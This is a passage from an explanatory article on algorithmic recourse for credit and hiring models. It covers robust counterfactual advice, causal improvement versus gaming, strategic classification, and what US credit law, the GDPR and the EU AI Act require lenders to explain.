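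Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, do this calculation for all the weights at once. The loss rises roughly like a bowl around the best model, so the models whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid, a kind of stretched sphere, in the space of possible weights. If θ is the best set of weights in a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to profile x is

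θᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

where H measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights change. The first term is the current score and the second is a safety margin, which is largest for profiles that depend on weights the data barely pin down. The method looks for the closest profile whose lowest score still reaches the threshold.

Turbal and colleagues tested the advice on models retrained from different random starting points and on models with perturbed weights. The table shows results for neural networks on FICO's home-equity data. A recommendation counts as robust only if it leads to a favorable decision from every test model, and the distance is how much the person's features must change.

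| Method | Robust to retraining | Distance | Robust to disturbed weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ElliCE** | 100% | 3.5 | 100% | 5.1 |
| **Interval abstractions** | 100% | 4.0 | 96% | 5.7 |
| **T:Rex** | 83% | 3.1 | 0% | 2.8 |

ElliCE was also much faster than interval abstractions, taking 1.8 seconds instead of 242. But Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, protecting against a wider set of models requires a strictly larger change. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only the weights in the last layer. The test models were all fitted to much the same data, so a perfect result here doesn't mean the advice would still work in a recession.

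### Sharing the burden

Robust recourse makes applicants do extra work to protect themselves against the lender's future choices. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that this is unfair, and that some applicants have to do more of this work than others. Models with nearly equal accuracy agree most about profiles that closely resemble many past successes, so robust advice pushes people towards those profiles, most of which usually come from the majority group.

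Three robust recourse methods, including ElliCE, were tested on 39 datasets in 7,020 runs. In most settings, when advice survived retraining more often, the gap in "social burden" between groups was also larger. Social burden combines how often a group is refused with how much its members must change. Some methods kept increasing the changes people had to make even after all of their advice survived retraining. These are correlations across methods and settings, but they fit the theory.

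Ganesh and colleagues suggest that lenders do some of the work. When a lender retrains, it can build several models of similar accuracy and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a recommendation has a probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Three models raise the chance from 50% to 87.5% when p = 0.5, but even ten raise it only to about 10% when p = 0.01. The method therefore mostly helps people near the threshold, which seems right because a lender shouldn't search for a model that approves someone who almost certainly can't repay.

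The formula applies to one applicant at a time, but the lender has to choose a single model for everybody, and the model that keeps one person's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing the best of ten models still preserved more advice than choosing at random, and choosing from 100 preserved even more, without widening the gaps between groups. Developers often train many models anyway, so this improvement takes little extra work. Its main drawback for applicants is that it protects them only at a lender that chooses its model this way, whereas robust advice may also help them at other lenders.

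### Advice as a promise

A lender could instead guarantee the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations agree by contract to give people the decision they want if they meet the stated terms within a set period. An applicant told to earn $58,000 within two years would get the loan on reaching that income, whatever the new model predicted.

Ferrario and Loi think it would be irresponsible for a bank to promise unconditionally to honour its past advice. In a sudden downturn, a bank that kept that promise might make so many bad loans that it collapsed and could no longer lend to anyone. They propose that banks attach an expiry date to the promise, or name in advance the conditions that would cancel it, such as a large fall in a public economic index. If a condition depends on the bank's private accounts, an independent auditor should be able to check it.

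They also suggest adding the promised profiles to the training data, labelled as creditworthy, so that the new model learns to approve most of them. The bank could then tell applicants that it expects to honour, say, 90% of its advice in normal times and 70% in a mild downturn. This helps people decide how much to rely on the advice, but they still can't know whether it will be honoured in their own case. The added profiles also describe people who haven't repaid anything yet, so too many of them could make the model less accurate. An explicit promise with an expiry date is easier to understand and doesn't distort the model.

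### What monotonicity preserves

Monotonicity gives partial protection against retraining. If the new model is monotonic in the same features and the same directions as the old one, an applicant's improvements still can't lower their score, but they may not be enough for approval. If the hypothetical lender raises its threshold from 45 to 50, an applicant who has just reached $58,000 is refused again, though they are five points short rather than the 15 they would have been without the improvement. The new model could also ignore card use, so someone who spent a year cutting it would gain nothing.

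Monotonicity also makes robust advice simpler. If every model the lender might adopt is monotonic, the lowest score among them is monotonic too, so an applicant who overshoots a robust target still qualifies under all of them.

A lender that won't promise a particular decision could therefore still promise never to reverse the direction of a feature's effect on the score. This would be a much easier commitment to make, since constraints in sensible directions usually reduce accuracy only slightly, and the lender wouldn't have to make any particular loan.

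### Repaying a debt and moving it

Suppose the refused applicant has a card with a $10,000 limit and owes $3,000 on it. If they pay off $2,000 from their earnings, their card use falls to 10% and their score rises to 45. If they borrow the $2,000 from a relative instead, their score rises just as much, but they still owe $3,000 in total. Only the first plan makes them more likely to repay the lender.

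Researchers call a change improvement if it makes the outcome the score predicts better, and gaming if it raises only the score. A monotonic score rewards both equally, and someone who can read the formula can find either. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of gaming in which someone opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score.

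In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in terms of cause and effect. A company might use a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. A master's degree in software engineering teaches people to program, so it is a cause of being qualified. Frequent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is an effect, because good programmers tend to share a lot of code. The company could advise a rejected candidate to get the degree or to increase their activity, but free tools can generate that activity automatically. If many candidates used them, activity would stop predicting ability and the next model would no longer use it, so following the advice would no longer help candidates get interviews.

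### Working out what an action will do

Causal recourse recommends actions instead of target values, and calculates how each action will affect the other features. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the necessary raise is

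0.5 / (1 − α)

When α is 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of 1, twice the apparent amount. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

A lender may not be able to work out such effects for an individual, even from a perfect experiment. In another example, adapted here, a training course raises the average score from 0 to 1, and approval requires a score of 1. Everyone might gain exactly one point, or the course might reverse the order, so that people who were above average end up equally far below the new average. The group that took the course would have the same distribution of scores in both cases, so comparing it with a group that didn't can't show which case is true. Someone who starts at 0.5 would finish at 1.5 in the first case and be approved, but would stay at 0.5 in the second and be rejected.

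Luck also changes between attempts. Plečko and colleagues consider a student who failed an exam without attending office hours, where teaching assistants help with the material. The exam score is

attendance + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where attendance is 0 or 1, the other three vary normally around zero, and 1 is a pass. Suppose the student scored 0. If nothing else changed, attending would bring the score to exactly 1. But only ability stays the same, while stress and sleep will differ on the day of the retake. The chance of passing is then 50% for a student who attends, and about 29% for one who ignores the advice. The recommendation is good, but it would be wrong to present it as a guarantee.

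Plečko and colleagues provide ways to estimate such chances. The most reliable ones use records of the same people before and after they acted on advice. A lender could collect such records from applicants who reapply. Without them, it has to assume how a person's two results are related.

### Aiming for the outcome instead of the score

Even causal recourse can recommend gaming the model, because it is usually still designed to change the model's prediction. König and colleagues compare causal recourse and counterfactual explanations with improvement-focused recourse, which recommends the easiest action that would probably make the person qualified.

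One of their tests used a causal model based on real data about college students' grades. They made it easier to change an effect than a cause, so causal recourse and counterfactual explanations both recommended changing the effect. When they retrained the predictive model on data that included people who had followed the advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% under these two approaches but didn't change under improvement-focused recourse. They set the difficulty of each change to bring out the contrast, so the size of the drop isn't good evidence about real colleges, but the reason for it applies more generally.

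Even advice to change a cause can fail. In a made-up version of the interview example, 55% of candidates with a degree are qualified. The company rejects candidates who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. These candidates are less able to work independently, which the model can't observe directly, so only 18% of them are qualified once they have the degree. They now look identical to the other graduates. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the retrained model rejects every graduate, including those the original model would have accepted. König and colleagues prove that leaving effects such as GitHub activity out of both the model and the advice prevents this, though it may reduce accuracy.

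Avasarala and colleagues try to anticipate the whole cycle, in which a lender trains a model, applicants respond, and the lender retrains. They look for a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. In their version, the lender recommends the action

a = (κ/2) · C⁻¹Gw

where w contains the model's weights, G records how each action changes every feature, directly or indirectly, C contains the costs of the actions, and κ sets how strongly people respond. An action is attractive if it is cheap and also improves other features that the model rewards.

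Repeated retraining never stabilized on partly simulated loan data when people responded strongly, but it stabilized within a few rounds on Taiwanese credit card data. Models that accounted for people's responses predicted better than ones that didn't, and their advantage grew as the responses got stronger. However, the method assumes that the lender knows which features affect which. Nobody in either dataset had followed any advice, and the mathematical guarantee of stability covers only responses far weaker than those in the tests.

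### Can recourse lead to more mistakes?

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that offering recourse can increase a model's error rate even if people truly improve. The usual advice takes people only as far as the decision threshold, where the model is least certain.

Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. About ten of these refusals are mistakes. The lender then helps all 100 reach the approval threshold, where each has a 50% chance of repaying, and approves them. About 50 default, so the number of mistakes rises from about ten to about 50. If the applicants had only raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay, about 90 would default.

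In a simulated example, recourse raised the error rate from about 10% to 31% when the improvement was real and to 50% when it wasn't. On real data, Fokkema and colleagues had to estimate how people would have behaved after changing. Errors increased in most of the tests on census and home-equity data, and the results for a third dataset were inconclusive. On the census data, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression with the search by Wachter and colleagues, but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees.

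The result is worrying when people game the score, but much less so when they improve. In the example, the number of applicants able to repay rises from 10 to 50. The lender would also make 50 mistakes if it refused them all, because each has a 50% chance of repaying. If the lender sets its threshold at its break-even point, approving people who truly reach it costs the lender nothing on average. Borrowers who default may still be worse off than if they had been refused, which is a good reason to advise people to aim well above the threshold.

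Fokkema and colleagues also show that a lender can cancel the effect of its own advice. Suppose everyone can add up to ten points to their score, and the lender raises its threshold from 45 to 55. Only people who already had at least 45 can reach the new threshold, so the same people get loans as before. If the extra points come from gaming, everyone's effort is wasted. If they come from improvement, defaults fall, but borrowers who scored between 45 and 54 have to work for loans they would otherwise have got at once.

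### Do published rules invite gaming?

Organisations often argue that publishing their rules would let people game them and make the predictions less accurate. The GitHub example suggests this is a real risk. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, note that secrecy is not generally considered a robust solution. People can infer a rule from the decisions it produces, and secrecy gives insiders an advantage.

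Kleinberg and Raghavan ask instead when a rule can make honest effort the best strategy. Their main example is a teacher who sees only test and homework marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds two marks to each, an hour of cheating adds three to the test, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the grade is the average of the two marks, studying raises it most, because an hour of studying adds 2 while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5.

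If an hour of studying added only one point to each of the two marks, no monotonic rule could encourage studying. A student who split the hour between cheating and copying would gain 1.5 points on each, and a monotonic rule can't give a lower grade for better marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to encouraging the intended effort. If any monotonic rule can encourage it, a linear one can too.

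This is a strong argument for simple rules because it means a black box is no better at encouraging honest effort. It doesn't show that the linear rule would predict as accurately. It also assumes that people choose the best strategy and that the rule-maker knows what each kind of effort achieves, which may vary from person to person.

A rule can also encourage harmful behaviour even when nobody cheats. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps. Families may avoid help they need for fear of looking high-risk.

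If a rule rewards only the causes of a good outcome, people who try to raise their scores will tend to improve their prospects too. But those causes are hard to identify. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that any method for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a non-trivial problem of causal inference. A lender's records may show that people with low card use repay more often, but not whether cutting card use makes anyone more likely to repay. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that designing such rules can be computationally hard even when everyone knows both the rule and the causes.

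Publishing a rule is therefore safest when its features are hard to fake and there is independent evidence that they matter. For example, a lender could reduce gaming by counting total debt instead of card use. Moving a balance to another lender would then no longer help, though the lender still wouldn't know about a loan from a relative.

### Competing for limited places

Recourse can also fail because other people follow their advice. Suppose a lender has money for only two loans, and four applicants score 60, 50, 44 and 40. The top two get the loans, and the lender tells the others to reach 50. If both do, three people tie for the second loan and each has a one-in-three chance of getting it. The applicant who originally scored 50 may lose the loan even though their score hasn't changed.

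*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies recourse on four real and two simulated datasets. The scoring model stays the same, but the threshold moves so that a fixed share of people succeed, usually 40%. At 40%, even if every successful applicant lost their place to someone who had been refused, only 40 of every 60 refused people could get in.

Following advice to reach the original threshold took effort but hardly improved people's chances compared with doing nothing. Setting the same higher target for everyone worked better. Personal targets had the highest success rates but usually required more effort. In one test on Californian income data, the typical effort, measured as distance between profiles, was 0.75 with personal targets and 0.59 with a common one.

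Allowing people to make larger changes helped more of them succeed, though not always efficiently. On the same data but with a different scoring model, raising the maximum effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who succeeded under Jabbari's main method from 10% to 51%. Average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11, whereas a shared target achieved about the same success rate with an average effort of 0.61.

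The main method can also advise some people not to try. In one simulation, this cut the average effort by a third and barely reduced the success rate, because those people would probably have failed anyway. But the method can distribute opportunities unequally. On another set of census data, it recommended changes to 84% of the men who could have reached the original threshold and 67% of the women who could have. It raised success rates by about 23 percentage points among refused men and 11 among refused women.

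All these gains displaced people who would otherwise have been accepted, and the experiments assume that those people do nothing to keep their places. But they could read a published rule and respond to it too, so the threshold would keep rising. This matters more for university admissions than for most loans, because a lender can often fund another reliable borrower but a university can't easily add a place. A university could still tell rejected applicants which improvements count, but it should describe last year's threshold as a guide that doesn't guarantee admission.

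## Does the law require interpretable or monotonic models?

Neither American credit law nor the EU's data protection and AI laws require a lender to use an interpretable or monotonic model. They require explanations, which are easier to give accurately if the model has these properties.

Laws differ in what they require a lender to explain. A duty to give reasons means naming the factors that counted against a person, such as the refused applicant's missed payment. A duty to explain the logic means describing how the system turns a person's data into a result, for example by adding points for income and deducting points for card use. A duty to offer a path to a different result would mean telling the applicant that an income of $58,000 would be enough. American credit law imposes only the duty to give reasons. EU law often requires an explanation of the logic too. The EU's highest court has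 accepted that describing a path to a different result may be one way to explain the logic, but hasn't required it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. The lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. A statement that cites only the lender's internal policy or a failing score isn't enough.

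The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, interprets this duty in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. For example, if the age of an applicant's car counted heavily, the letter has to mention it. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

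A lender with a scoring system can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average and listing the factors with the largest shortfalls. The commentary allows the lender to use the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose applicants who just pass the hypothetical lender's threshold have the average points shown below, which add up to 46. The averages for all applicants are the same as in the earlier SHAP example.

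| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 48 | 55 | 7 | 50 | 2 |
| **Missed payments** | −10 | −6 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| **Card use** | −15 | −17 | None | −20 | None |
| **Years in job** | 12 | 14 | 2 | 12 | None |

The main reason for the refusal is income if the lender uses the first average, and the missed payment if it uses the second. Neither comparison gives card use as the main reason. Barocas and colleagues point out that both methods identify an applicant's worst deficiencies instead of measuring the distance to the approval threshold.

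For an additive score, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives exactly the SHAP attributions. Explanations of this kind are limited as a guide to recourse, but American regulators accepted them in the 1985 commentary, decades before SHAP existed.

### Why "length of employment" is enough

Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation's sample form lists "length of employment" as a reason.

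This makes sense if the aim is only to identify the factor. Under its altered rule, the hypothetical lender could lawfully give the same reason to an applicant with too few years in the job and to one with too many.

Congress seems to have wanted more than this. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage from the Act's legislative history, which states that applicants should benefit from learning, for example, that the problem was their "short residence in the area" or recent change of job. Those examples tell applicants which direction of change would help. The commentary's shorter wording does so only if applicants can assume that the model is monotonic, which Regulation B doesn't require.

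The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a decision relies on a credit report. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that the law also covers employers, landlords and insurers. If a lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision, so they don't replace the reasons that Regulation B requires.

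### American guidance on complex models

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the explanations' accuracy, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. This came close to an official preference for white-box models. The 2023 circular explained that ticking a reason on the sample form was enough only if that reason was specific and a principal reason for the refusal.

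The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders have the same duty as before, because the circulars interpreted the law without changing it, and the commentary has no exception for complex models. A National Consumer Law Center article (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court. But the CFPB no longer warns lenders against relying on unverified SHAP scores.

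In April 2026, the CFPB amended a different part of Regulation B, removing the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's summary of the amendments, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to refusal notices.

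Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance too. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The new text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, treats complexity as a source of risk. It mentions interpretability only once, as one of several practical ways to assess whether a model's design is sound, and doesn't mention monotonicity. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can act against illegal or unsafe practices. The validation teams that Tan describes, which would reject a scorecard that gave higher scores for heavier card use, are therefore following professional practice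 rather than a federal rule.

Outside credit, two American courts have reached different conclusions about secret models, but neither required an interpretable one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, even though defendants couldn't examine the formula, as long as the score wasn't decisive and came with written warnings. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that using secret performance scores they couldn't check denied them due process.

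### How a bank gets reasons from a constrained model

Nair and colleagues propose a method for calculating the reasons for a denial that works with any model. The bank chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve, then divides the difference between that applicant's score and the denied applicant's score among the features. With an additive model, this takes one subtraction per feature. The division is harder when the effect of one feature depends on another.

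Suppose the hypothetical lender switches to boosted trees that are monotonic in income and card use. Its reference applicant earns $60,000, uses 10% of their card limit and otherwise matches the refused applicant. The model gives these scores:

| | Card use of 30% | Card use of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Income of $48,000** | 35 | 39 |
| **Income of $60,000** | 43 | 55 |

The difference to explain is 55 − 35 = 20 points. Raising income adds 8 points if card use stays at 30%, but 16 if card use is already 10%. The method takes the average:

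contribution of income = ½[(43 − 35) + (55 − 39)] = 12

Card use gets the other 8 points, so the letter would list income first. The letter wouldn't reveal that neither change alone is enough to reach the threshold of 45.

With more features, the bank averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be changed, as SHAP does. This version, Baseline Shapley, requires up to 2ᴷ runs of the model for K features, or 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for 30. Nair and colleagues show that it is much quicker if the model is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. The bank can then handle each pair of features separately with four calculations, or 1,740 in total for 30 features.

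Monotonicity makes these reasons easier to interpret. Each step in the calculation changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, so a constrained feature can count against the applicant only if their value is worse than the reference applicant's.

The reasons still depend heavily on which reference applicant the lender chooses. Nair and colleagues report that banks commonly choose one with the best or nearly best value for every feature. Suppose the lender did this under its original formula, with a reference applicant who earned $120,000, had no missed payments or card use, and had spent five years in their job. The refused applicant would fall short by 72 points for income, 15 for card use, 10 for the missed payment and 8 for time in the job. Income would be the main reason for almost everyone, and card use, which neither of the commentary's comparisons picked out, would come second.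 A lender whose results differ this much can't rely on the commentary's approval of methods with substantially similar results.

Nair and colleagues suggest that typical values, such as medians, may be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest approved profile, which would bring the reasons much closer to recourse. But that profile differs between applicants, so the bank may struggle to explain its choices to customers. The threshold's position in feature space is also only an estimate from data.

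### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations that use personal data, including employers and public agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

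Credit agencies once had a way around these rules, because the company that calculates a score often isn't the one that decides on the loan. In the *SCHUFA* case, C-634/21, a lender turned down a woman after an unfavourable report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so she could not have got the information from either of them.

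On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into a contract. The credit agency then has to justify its scoring under Article 22 of the GDPR and explain the logic under Article 15. If the score plays only a minor part in a decision that a person makes, these duties may not apply.

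In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

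A lender therefore can't comply by handing over 1,000 decision trees, but it doesn't have to replace them with a scorecard. It may be able to comply by giving counterfactual explanations. The explanation must cover the principles actually applied, so using a simpler approximation of the model to explain a decision is risky if the two don't match in the applicant's case.

Trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from explaining an automated decision. If the company believes disclosure would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The company may therefore still be able to keep part of its model secret. The EU Court of Justice also ruled that national law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did.

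The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers additional rights when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and for a review of the decision.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems for credit scoring and hiring, and some used in education, law enforcement and public benefits. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

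This is closer to a duty to give reasons than a duty to explain the full logic. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person helps make. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a refused borrower may have to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive instead.

On a plain reading of the AI Act, the right to explanation in Article 86 is already in effect, but it isn't entirely clear whether anyone can use it yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Under the revised *Article 113*, however, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from a list of exceptions that doesn't include Article 86.

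But the exceptions do include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then none of its models legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't cover them. The text of Article 113 doesn't settle this.

### How close do these laws come to requiring a type of model?

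The laws differ in which explanations they require:

| Law | Reasons | Logic | Path to a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Fair Credit Reporting Act** | Only key factors in a credit score | No | No |
| **GDPR** | Only as part of the logic | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Optional, as a way to explain the logic |
| **Consumer Credit Directive** | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | No, but the borrower can request a review |
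| **AI Act, Article 86** | Main elements of the decision | Only the system's role | No |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability. From December 2027, Article 13 will require developers to make these high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. But Article 14, on human oversight, refers to the interpretation tools available, which suggests an opaque model with good post-hoc explanations could comply. The transparency required by Article 13 is also meant for the lender's staff rather than its applicants.

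American law comes closest to requiring monotonicity in a rule about age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but they can't give applicants aged 62 or over fewer points for age than the most favoured younger group. If people aged 30 to 44 get 12 points, people aged 62 or over must get at least 12. The rule doesn't require the score to be monotonic in age, because a lender could still give people aged 45 to 61 only 8 points.

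Otherwise, interpretability and monotonicity just make the law easier to comply with. With the hypothetical lender's formula, finding the reasons for a decision takes simple arithmetic, and explaining the logic takes four lines. The formula might also fall outside the American model-risk guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic and rules with no statistical theory behind them.

Monotonicity would become more useful to lenders if the CFPB required refusal letters to state whether a factor was too high or too low. A lender with a fully monotonic model could add the direction without further calculation, while one with an unconstrained model would have to check each applicant's case and might find that no single direction was right.
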